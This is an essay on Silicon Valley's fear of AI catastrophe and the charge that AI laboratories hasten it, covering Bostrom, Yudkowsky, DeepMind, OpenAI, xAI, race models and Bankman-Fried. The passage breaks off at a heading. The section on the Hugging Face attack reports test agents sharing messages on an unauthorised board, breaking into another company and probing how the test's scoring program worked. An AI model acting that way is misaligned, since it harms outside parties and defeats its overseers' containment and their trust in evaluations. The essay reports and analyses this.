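# Silicon Valley's fear of catastrophe and the charge that it hastens what it fears

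## The beliefs, the people and the charge against them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Over the past 25 years, it has become a preoccupation of Silicon Valley. Some people there who say they fear such an outcome have founded companies to build such systems, invested in those companies, or become known for forecasting what the systems will do.

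Critics charge these people with hastening the catastrophe they predict. They argue that the warnings work as advertisements, that each new company founded in the name of safety gives the others a reason to hurry, and that the fear has made some of its spokesmen rich. The usual reply, the counterfactual argument, is that the danger is real and somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people had better be among the builders. This argument comes up in almost every dispute about the AI laboratories.

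### The movements

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the subject its name. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, falls outside the definition because humanity could recover from it. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, partly to study such risks, according to *Existential risk*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that his definition is needlessly strict and treats the great violence of history as less important. That is a fair complaint about where attention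 goes, but it doesn't bear on whether AI could cause extinction.

The rationalist community grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias (2006), LessWrong (started by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009) and Slate Star Codex (2013). Its members try to reason with explicit probabilities and correct for known errors in human judgement. Many came to regard AI as the gravest danger humanity faces. Several technology founders, including Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, gave money or other support to the community's institutions and writers.

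Effective altruism (EA), which overlaps heavily with the rationalists, tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, using evidence and calculation. The name dates from 2011, and the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill did much to shape the movement. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was an early supporter who pledged in 2010 to give away at least a tenth of his income, according to CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk* (November 2026).

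Longtermism applies the same habit of calculation to the distant future. MacAskill, quoted by CNN, calls the well-being of future generations "a key moral priority of our time". A stronger version holds that effects on the far future matter more than anything else about an action. In *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Thornley explains how the philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill reach that view. Suppose humanity has one chance in a thousand of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. The expected number of future lives (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is then 100 trillion. Allowing for settlement in space or for digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable figure is at least 10²⁴. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction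 over the next hundred years by about one part in 2.2 million, which comes to some 200 million extra expected lives for each $100. The best charities that work on present needs save about 0.025 lives for the same $100. Nearly all of that gap comes from the assumed number of future lives.

Accelerationists want AI developed faster. Their organised movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began with a newsletter that four pseudonymous writers published in May 2022. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that the best known of them was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Supporters, including the investor and manifesto-writer Marc Andreessen, generally consider the risk of extinction negligible and trust competition more than government to deal with any risk there is. They call people who fear an AI catastrophe "doomers". The computer scientist Timnit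 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see less difference between the two sides. They group rationalism, EA and longtermism in a single bundle of ideologies, TESCREAL, which they blame for the pursuit of general AI.

### One premise, hope and fear

Both camps share the premise that machines far cleverer than people are possible and would decide the future. In 1965 I. J. Good proposed that machines able to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and it is now called recursive self-improvement. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards,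 and asked whether people could guide events so as to survive. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought superintelligence would be "the most important invention ever made" because it would do scientific research with superhuman efficiency. The premise gives those who accept it grounds for both enormous hope and enormous fear, while those who reject it have little reason to join either camp.

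Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, showed how the premise can support first haste, then caution. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have at least sketched, each star could power about 10⁴² computing operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated human minds at a time. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forfeits 10³⁸ lives, or some 10²⁹ a second. Even if only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

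Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed, though he grants that the argument so far seems to favor building as fast as possible. The delays that people can realistically cause last years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last, whereas extinction would lose the whole future. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay, but according to the forum entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use it to mean the loss from extinction or a flawed expansion.

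The conclusion depends on whose lives count. Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares about making lives go well but sees no loss in lives that never begin. For her, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, a terrible loss but one on the same scale as world poverty or disease. Speed becomes urgent again if she sees even a 1 per cent chance that some living people will survive long enough, perhaps through life extension, to enjoy what advanced technology brings. People die while they wait, so she has to weigh deaths from old age against deaths in a catastrophe. A laboratory founder who hopes AI will defeat disease within his lifetime is reasoning more like her than like the utilitarian who puts safety first, whatever movement he belongs to.

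A year earlier, Bostrom had given another reason for hurry in *Existential Risks*. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end, but still wrote that "getting superintelligence early is desirable", because it would help against other dangers, above all self-replicating nanotechnology. He also doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, and advised people to influence the order in which technologies arrive. The paper already contained much of the case that founders who were worried about AI later made for their laboratories.

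### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky began as a far more impatient builder than Bostrom ever was. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled reading a passage by Vinge about the point at which prediction fails, and knowing at once how he would spend his life. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed to create a "seed AI", a program that could redesign itself, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He set the deadline out of fear, because he considered nanotechnology the invention most likely to wipe out the human race and thought AI had to arrive first. The plan called for "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", and for supporters to oppose regulation of AI or evade it if it passed. It also allowed for a move to Australia or even China if American law became too inconvenient. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000 to carry on the work.

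In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that an argument about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998 made him notice for the first time that human survival was at stake. He still planned to rush ahead with AI, "but now, with a different reason". By the time of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in 2001, he was trying to design a benevolent machine. He did not stop until late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have led to disaster.

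In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) blamed the delay partly on status, because a researcher who says "I'm not ready to write code" loses standing with colleagues and the public. The main reason, he wrote, was that he had never felt in his gut that his own mistake could kill everyone. He suspected the same of other researchers. He thought they were driven by fears they could vividly imagine, such as a rival finishing first or a start-up running out of money, but that the possibility of killing six billion people did not feel real to them. In the comments on the essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, called Yudkowsky's new strategy risky because a project that solved safety before it built anything would probably not be first.

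Yudkowsky's 2008 essays are memoir written to teach a lesson, so their account of his motives deserves some caution. But the 1999 plan survives, and it supports the point most relevant to the charge, that a sincere fear of extinction can be a reason to build AI faster. The Institute changed direction, and Yudkowsky and colleagues later described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

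### Five claims in one charge

To say that someone hastened AI is to compare the actual world with one in which they kept quiet or took another job. Showing that a worried man founded a laboratory and that AI then advanced quickly is not enough, because AI might have advanced as quickly without him. A critic has to show that the accused brought AI forward and also that they left it less safe than it would have been, since on Bostrom's arithmetic a year more or less makes almost no difference unless somebody would have used the year to make the technology safer. The charge also combines five claims, and a person may be guilty on only one of them.

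One claim is that warnings attract builders. Anyone who says a machine could end the world is also saying it would be extremely powerful, and an investor or a general may hear only the second part. Good evidence would be letters, pitch documents or testimony from the time, in which founders or funders say a warning led them to enter the field. Recollections from years later are weaker, because it is more flattering to remember being worried than wanting to be first. Even good testimony would not show that a warning hastened the danger overall, since the same warning may have turned other people away from the field or towards safety research, or prompted a legislature to act. Yudkowsky's own start fits the claim badly, because he was drawn in by Vinge's picture of a future beyond human understanding and seems to have felt awe rather than alarm.

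Critics also say that each new company founded out of fear of catastrophe speeds up the others. There is strong evidence for this if a rival brings forward a release or shortens a safety test soon after a newcomer appears, and its staff mention the newcomer in internal messages. Two firms growing at the same time is poor evidence, since cheaper chips would produce the same pattern. One also needs to know where the founders and their money would have gone otherwise. The split may have changed the pace very little if they would have stayed at an existing laboratory, but a good deal if they would have stayed out of the field. A newcomer might also push rivals to hurry while shaming them into better safeguards, and both effects should then be counted.

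Another charge is that money and status distort the judgement of people who forecast doom. The best test would compare a person's forecasts before and after he had a stake, or compare people with and without a stake who know about equally much. It is not obvious whether a stake should lead people to overstate the danger or understate it. A company gains if customers think its product is powerful. It may also gain if fear leads to rules that suit the firm and not the public, which economists call regulatory capture. It loses if fear leads to a ban. Founders may plausibly overrate both the power of AI and their own fitness to control it. Bostrom cited a survey in which 94 per cent of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and there is no reason to expect founders to be more modest. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of EA, told CNN that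 its followers sometimes believe "they're going to be the hero that saves the world".

None of this would show that a forecast is false, because whether AI could destroy humanity depends on facts about AI. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a person's work, since it gives them a motive for error. People who sell fire extinguishers have a motive to exaggerate the risk of fire, but the risk is still real.

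The claim that very large stakes excuse reckless acts has a clear basis in the philosophy. Bostrom argued that even the slightest change in the odds of humanity's long future outweighs any delay, and if that is right, many other harms start to look small too. In a 2002 paper he defended a pre-emptive strike on a country that insisted on developing a technology likely to destroy the biosphere, but only after persuasion had failed and with no more force than necessary. Greaves and MacAskill set firmer limits. In Thornley's account, their argument about what people ought to do covers only acts that require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and violate no serious moral constraint. They also take seriously the objection that it is fanatical to spend $1 billion on a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe when the money could almost certainly help many people. They answer tentatively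 that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences of its own and that the real probabilities may not be so small. The texts alone therefore cannot show that anyone used the stakes to excuse recklessness. That would take an act that was reckless by ordinary standards, and records from before it went wrong in which the person gives the stakes as the reason. If greed would explain the act just as well, the philosophy may have played no real part in it.

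Finally, critics say that private protection weakens the motive to prevent harm. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks or less care over prevention when shielded from the consequences. The protection might be a bunker, or a portfolio that gains value as the world gets worse. Proving the claim would require evidence that owners believe their protection will work and do less about prevention than similar people without it. A well-stocked shelter might protect its owner during a pandemic or a breakdown of public order, but it offers little against a hostile superintelligence, and investment gains are useless to an owner who has died. A bunker should therefore hardly change the reasons that someone who really expects extinction has for trying to prevent it. The claim is more plausible for disasters that ruin or kill many people but leave the well-prepared alive.

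## DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI: laboratories founded by people who feared AI

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman two years after he warned Yudkowsky that a project which put safety first would probably lose. They meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost any intellectual task a person can. In 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI because they did not want Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to build AGI first. Musk later fell out with OpenAI, and in 2023 he founded xAI to compete with it. Founders of all three laboratories had said that AI might wipe out humanity, and OpenAI and xAI were also founded out of distrust of an older laboratory.

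### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Émile Torres quotes the line against him in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Legg thought human-level AI was as likely as not to arrive by 2028. When asked how likely badly made AI was to drive humanity extinct within about a year of reaching that level, he said it might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

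Legg's other answers at the time help explain why he went ahead. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he expected abstract work on its safety to be "very shaky" until they had something concrete to study. He also thought alarm could be dangerous, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might be panicking in secret, and an arms race could follow.

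DeepMind got its first money through people who were warning about the dangers of AI. In 2006, Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the benefits and dangers of advanced AI. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010. According to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Thiel. Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house and talked about chess. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), citing the *New York Times*, says he explained how the best players use the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, two pieces of equal value. Thiel invested $1.85 million.

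Thiel seems to have had mixed motives. According to The New Atlantis, he told the audience at the 2009 Summit that once he had heard of the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history attributes his investment partly to a liking for contrarian bets. By late 2012 he was unwilling to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, objections that have little to do with human survival.

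Torres also accuses Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, of having helped to start the race by investing early in DeepMind. Yudkowsky's blog posts had already convinced Tallinn that AI might end humanity. But his stake was too small to have launched the company. According to a comment under the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently by Tallinn himself, his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent. Yudkowsky's introduction and Thiel's investment, made when few investors took AGI seriously, are better evidence for the charge. The money did not last, and in 2014 the founders sold DeepMind to Google, largely because they were tired of raising funds.

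### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That year he also said, half joking, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Altman's private messages from those months are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and both sides released much of their early correspondence, which a forum user compiled as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed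 a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world and the staff earning "startup-like compensation if it works".

Altman made this counterfactual argument in private, months before there was a company to advertise, which is evidence that he was sincere. But the argument is incomplete. Even if nobody can stop AI for good, another laboratory makes the world safer only if it is more careful than the existing ones and does not push them into being less careful. Altman did not address how Google would react in his first email.

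In June he proposed a governing board of five (himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) and called safety "a first-class requirement". He also suggested delaying a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied "Agree on all".

From its first day, OpenAI was in a race with Google's DeepMind, at least for staff. On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had signed up. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to promise to ignore other offers. Musk had already insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. By February he was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would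 be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The founders also heard a serious objection early. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the released emails, told Musk that open publication of AI research might increase the danger, and pointed him to an essay on Slate Star Codex. Ilya Sutskever, the researcher Musk had recruited from Google, partly agreed. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AI drew nearer but should share everything for now, if only because it helped with recruitment.

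OpenAI also received money from donors who feared AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, granted it $30 million over three years, close to the $38 million that Musk gave in all. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence over how OpenAI handled safety, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on the board. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its own technical advisers and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. The funding may have encouraged some restraint. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between Musk and the others, relayed Altman's report that "Holden" was irked by talk of a for-profit company and had perhaps offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit.

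That talk had begun because computing had become expensive. Sutskever told Musk in mid-2017 that a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times more hardware to stay competitive. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. Donations seemed unlikely to cover later computing costs. In the negotiations over forming a company, Musk asked for more than half the shares and for initial control, which he said he would soon give up.

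Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, refused. They wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He feared that Hassabis might set one up, and they saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk do the same. They also admitted that the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" had been driving their decisions, and that they had kept quiet about control because their own shares looked good enough. This is unusually strong evidence that a financial stake can distort the judgement of people who believe they are deciding humanity's future, because they wrote it at the time and against their own interest. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough.

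In January 2018 Musk said OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. Brockman answered that the founders were "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Musk left the board in February. By March Altman was designing an investment that would pay large companies up to 50 times their money.

### Musk, xAI and the trial

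Musk signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Nevada company records show that he had incorporated X.AI on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter. In July he announced xAI. He argued that an AI built to be curious about the universe would be safer, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

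Critics suspected that Musk wanted his rivals to stand still while he caught up. The dates are consistent with that, and a pause on systems beyond GPT-4 would barely have slowed a laboratory with no model of its own. But the dates are equally consistent with Musk wanting everyone to stop and expecting that nobody would. Either way, he had added a competitor to a race he was calling too dangerous.

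The contradiction arose again in April 2026, when Musk testified in Oakland, California, as the first witness in his case against OpenAI. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all", Fortune (2026) reported. He traced OpenAI's origin to an argument with Larry Page, the Google co-founder. Page, he said, had told him it would be fine if AI wiped out humans so long as AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk had often told the story before, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who witnessed the argument, described Page's accusation in *Life 3.0* (2017). The emails of 2016 show that Musk feared DeepMind too.

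Musk also testified that the only way to prevent the worst was to keep AI away from people trying to make money on it, and later conceded that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Asked why he had not made xAI a charity, he answered that "for profit companies can be socially beneficial". Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that when his lawyer pressed to introduce evidence on extinction, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company "in the exact space".

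Musk complained that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business behind his back. OpenAI says on its website that Musk questioned the non-profit structure in November 2015, before the launch, and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it. Altman told the court that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

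On 18 May the jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The case made a remarkable set of documents public, but the court never ruled on whether the founders had betrayed their mission and made no finding about anyone's motives. The jurors also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes. Musk promised to appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

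### How careful people can end up in a reckless race

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and may cause a disaster that none of them wants. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI turns out well rather than causing a disaster for everybody.

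A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's strength, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can win by cutting its own to just under 0.4. Winning at that level is worth almost 0.4 to it, while losing is worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so it cuts. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own level to 0.4. The other team would then have to drop below 0.2 to win, but losing is already worth 0.2 to it, so it has no reason to cut further. The leader wins and has a 60 per cent chance of destroying everyone. Both teams would have been better off if both had taken full precautions.

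When the teams know each other's strength, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 in the example increases the risk from 60 to 80 per cent. If *e* is 0.2 or below, the leader does not cut corners on safety. Extra teams increase the risk because they tend to shrink the lead. With *e* at 0.5, a third team 0.1 behind the leader also raises the risk to 80 per cent.

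Less obviously, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise the risk. Suppose two teams have capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1, and *e* is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is about 67 per cent. A team that can see it is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety will win the race. An informed leader with a long lead can be careful, but long leads are too rare to offset the added risk in close races.

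Under this model, OpenAI's founding appears to have increased the risk. It added a team to the race, and Musk's view of a DeepMind victory put his own enmity, *e*, close to 1. The laboratories also knew a good deal about one another. Sutskever's emails, for example, included estimates of how many processors each part of Google had. But the model has only one race with one winner, and it includes no way for a team to make another team's AI safer. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers did help each other in 2017, when they jointly published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour.

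Founders can also try to lower the enmity. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to assist it. If rivals believed this promise, *e* would fall close to 0, but OpenAI would judge which projects deserved the help. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead cites the Armstrong model on enmity in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), and asks for changes to American antitrust policy so that laboratories can test models and share safety research together without fear of prosecution. In June 2026, Hassabis spoke of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for "smart regulation", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

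Well-meaning groups with no enmity between them can still go wrong, through what Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Each group judges independently whether a risky project is worth doing, and the project goes ahead if even one says yes. Suppose the project is harmful and each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one group acts is 41 per cent with five groups and 65 per cent with ten. The group that acts is the one that most overestimated the project's value. Bostrom and his colleagues therefore want any group considering such a project to take into account that the others have held back.

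The curse only partly describes the AI founders. They read the same books and talked to one another, so they did not judge independently, and because DeepMind was already at work, Altman could not have prevented anything by not starting a lab. But the email Musk received in January 2016 was the kind of dissent a founder should have weighed, and Sutskever answered it in one paragraph.

In 2018 two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned against describing AI development as a race. Writing mainly about nations, they argued that such talk encourages people to cut corners and treat possible partners as enemies, and that it can help to start a race that did not exist before. Musk's emails contain a small example. In July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about Beijing's AI plans and called it perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed "100%"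 and set out a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project. A year earlier Musk had told them that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Overestimating rivals makes everyone less safe when a losing team can catch up by skimping on safety, though it may be sound advice in most industries.

### Would the laboratories have come anyway?

Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

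Yudkowsky did not want such credit. He had already condemned OpenAI's launch, which he thought had destroyed the cooperation developing among researchers and shifted attention to who would own the dangerous machine. His objection is a reason to blame Musk and Altman, who chose to build, but it doesn't show that the warnings played no part in their choice.

Torres thinks Altman was partly teasing but basically right, and finds it plausible that without the doomers, as Torres calls them, "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". A writer with very different politics agrees, in an essay in Palladium, that the warnings inspired OpenAI and other laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and would be supremely powerful.

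Mallaby's account of the introduction to Thiel supports Altman's remark in the case of DeepMind. The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a blog post in early 2015, so he clearly knew some of the literature on AI risk. But in the email that proposed the laboratory, he gave Google as his reason. He seems to have thought the subject important because he feared AI in general, but his urgency came from fear of Google.

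The same *OpenAI Email Archives* contain the best argument that such laboratories would have appeared anyway. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been "right all along" and had only lacked modern hardware. He thought that researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough of it. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, by then at Tesla, told Musk that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s and that computing power and data drove progress. Sutskever guessed that Google Brain, Google's other AI group, had about 100,000 processors. Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. Google and Facebook had built these groups for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons. Google researchers also published the transformer in 2017, the design on which OpenAI later based its language models.

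This is a good answer to Torres's strongest claim. Deep learning would have arrived even if nobody had written about extinction, and rich companies would have competed over it. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI against the charge of speeding up that competition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and by February they had announced their own chatbot. OpenAI's founders had set it up to keep Google from winning, and it made Google hurry. Their fear of AI probably brought the chatbot race forward by some years at most, and nobody can say whether those years would have been spent making the technology safer. Amodei and others took the same gamble when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

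### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

The computer scientist Cal Newport blames the laboratories' recklessness on their founders' beliefs. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race to the most powerful technology ever made will care less about the damage they do on the way. By his account, OpenAI took an ordinary kind of software agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran a great many copies with poor containment, because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone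 towards superintelligence. He considers superintelligence far out of reach, if it is possible at all, but his argument doesn't depend on that, since a false belief can make people just as reckless as a true one.

The investigations support his complaint about the fences. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers. An agent that has learned to seek high scores might well behave like that, whatever its makers believe about the future of humanity.

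Newport's claim, however, is about the people who set up the test, so the agents' goals can't settle it. His evidence is conversations with unnamed sources close to the companies. He concedes that OpenAI's interest in a stock market flotation may have added pressure to produce an impressive result. Laboratories also have a safety reason to measure how well a model can hack, because they can't decide what to release without knowing. One of Newport's readers made a similar point under his essay, arguing that the companies have to test such agents because rivals, criminals and hostile states will run them anyway. This repeats Altman's argument of May 2015 and has the same weakness, since the need to test dangerous agents doesn't excuse isolating them badly.

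OpenAI's next steps do not fit well with the picture of a company that would risk anything to win. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. But it did so under heavy public scrutiny, and only after another company had suffered the harm. To show that belief in a decisive race caused the attack, Newport would need messages from before July in which somebody at OpenAI accepted weak isolation in order to reach superintelligence first. Without them, commercial rivalry explains the haste about as well. In the Armstrong model, a team competing for money cuts its precautions exactly as far as one trying to save the world, provided both mind losing equally.

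## Sam Bankman-Fried: expected value and the willingness to risk everything

Sam Bankman-Fried explained his attitude to risk in public while he was still one of the hundred richest Americans. There is therefore far more evidence about him than Newport had about OpenAI, since Newport had no message in which anyone there used humanity's future to excuse a risk. Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019 and promised to give away almost everything he made. The careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed him in February 2022, and its presenter, Rob Wiblin, called him the biggest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. FTX went bankrupt that November. A year later a jury found that he had defrauded its customers.

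### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. Someone who would be an average aid worker may do more good as a banker who pays the salaries of ten aid workers. William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and one of the idea's main promoters, suggested it to Bankman-Fried over lunch in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT. Bankman-Fried took up the idea and joined the trading firm Jane Street. In 2017 he started his own firm, Alameda Research, which made its first large profits by buying bitcoin in America and selling it in Japan, where the price was higher.

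Most people are right to be cautious with their savings. The first million dollars changes a person's life and the second changes it much less, so a coin toss that would either double the first million or wipe it out is a bad deal. Bankman-Fried thought this didn't apply to donors. Fighting one tropical disease can take a billion dollars a year, he told 80,000 Hours, and he guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running short of good uses for it. Until then, each extra dollar does roughly as much good as the last. By this reasoning, a donor should judge a gamble by its average result and care very little about how widely the results vary, which economists call being risk-neutral. Wiblin agreed, saying that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

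Bankman-Fried said he had started FTX on this reasoning. Alameda was already doing well, and his estimate that a new exchange had a 20 per cent chance of any success was the most optimistic there. But the big exchanges were making a few billion dollars a year, and a fifth of that came to perhaps $400 million. He lowered this to about $100 million, since FTX might succeed without becoming the biggest, and still thought it worth trying. This was not reckless, because if the exchange had failed to attract users, he and his backers would have lost some time and money.

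The argument works best for small donors, because charities hardly notice if one donor in ten thousand goes broke. Bankman-Fried was supplying so much of the money in his field that his losses would hurt the whole field, and organisations that had hired people on the strength of his promises had no other donor whose gains could offset those losses. The argument also takes zero as the worst result. That is right for a man who gambles his own fortune, but an exchange holds other people's money, and its owner can leave those people worse off than if he had never gone into business.

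Bankman-Fried told Wiblin there was a less than 10 per cent chance that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion. Nine months later the money was gone, and 80,000 Hours withdrew its endorsement of him. Wiblin published clarifications of his own views on diminishing returns and risk aversion, according to 80,000 Hours (2022).

### Double or nothing

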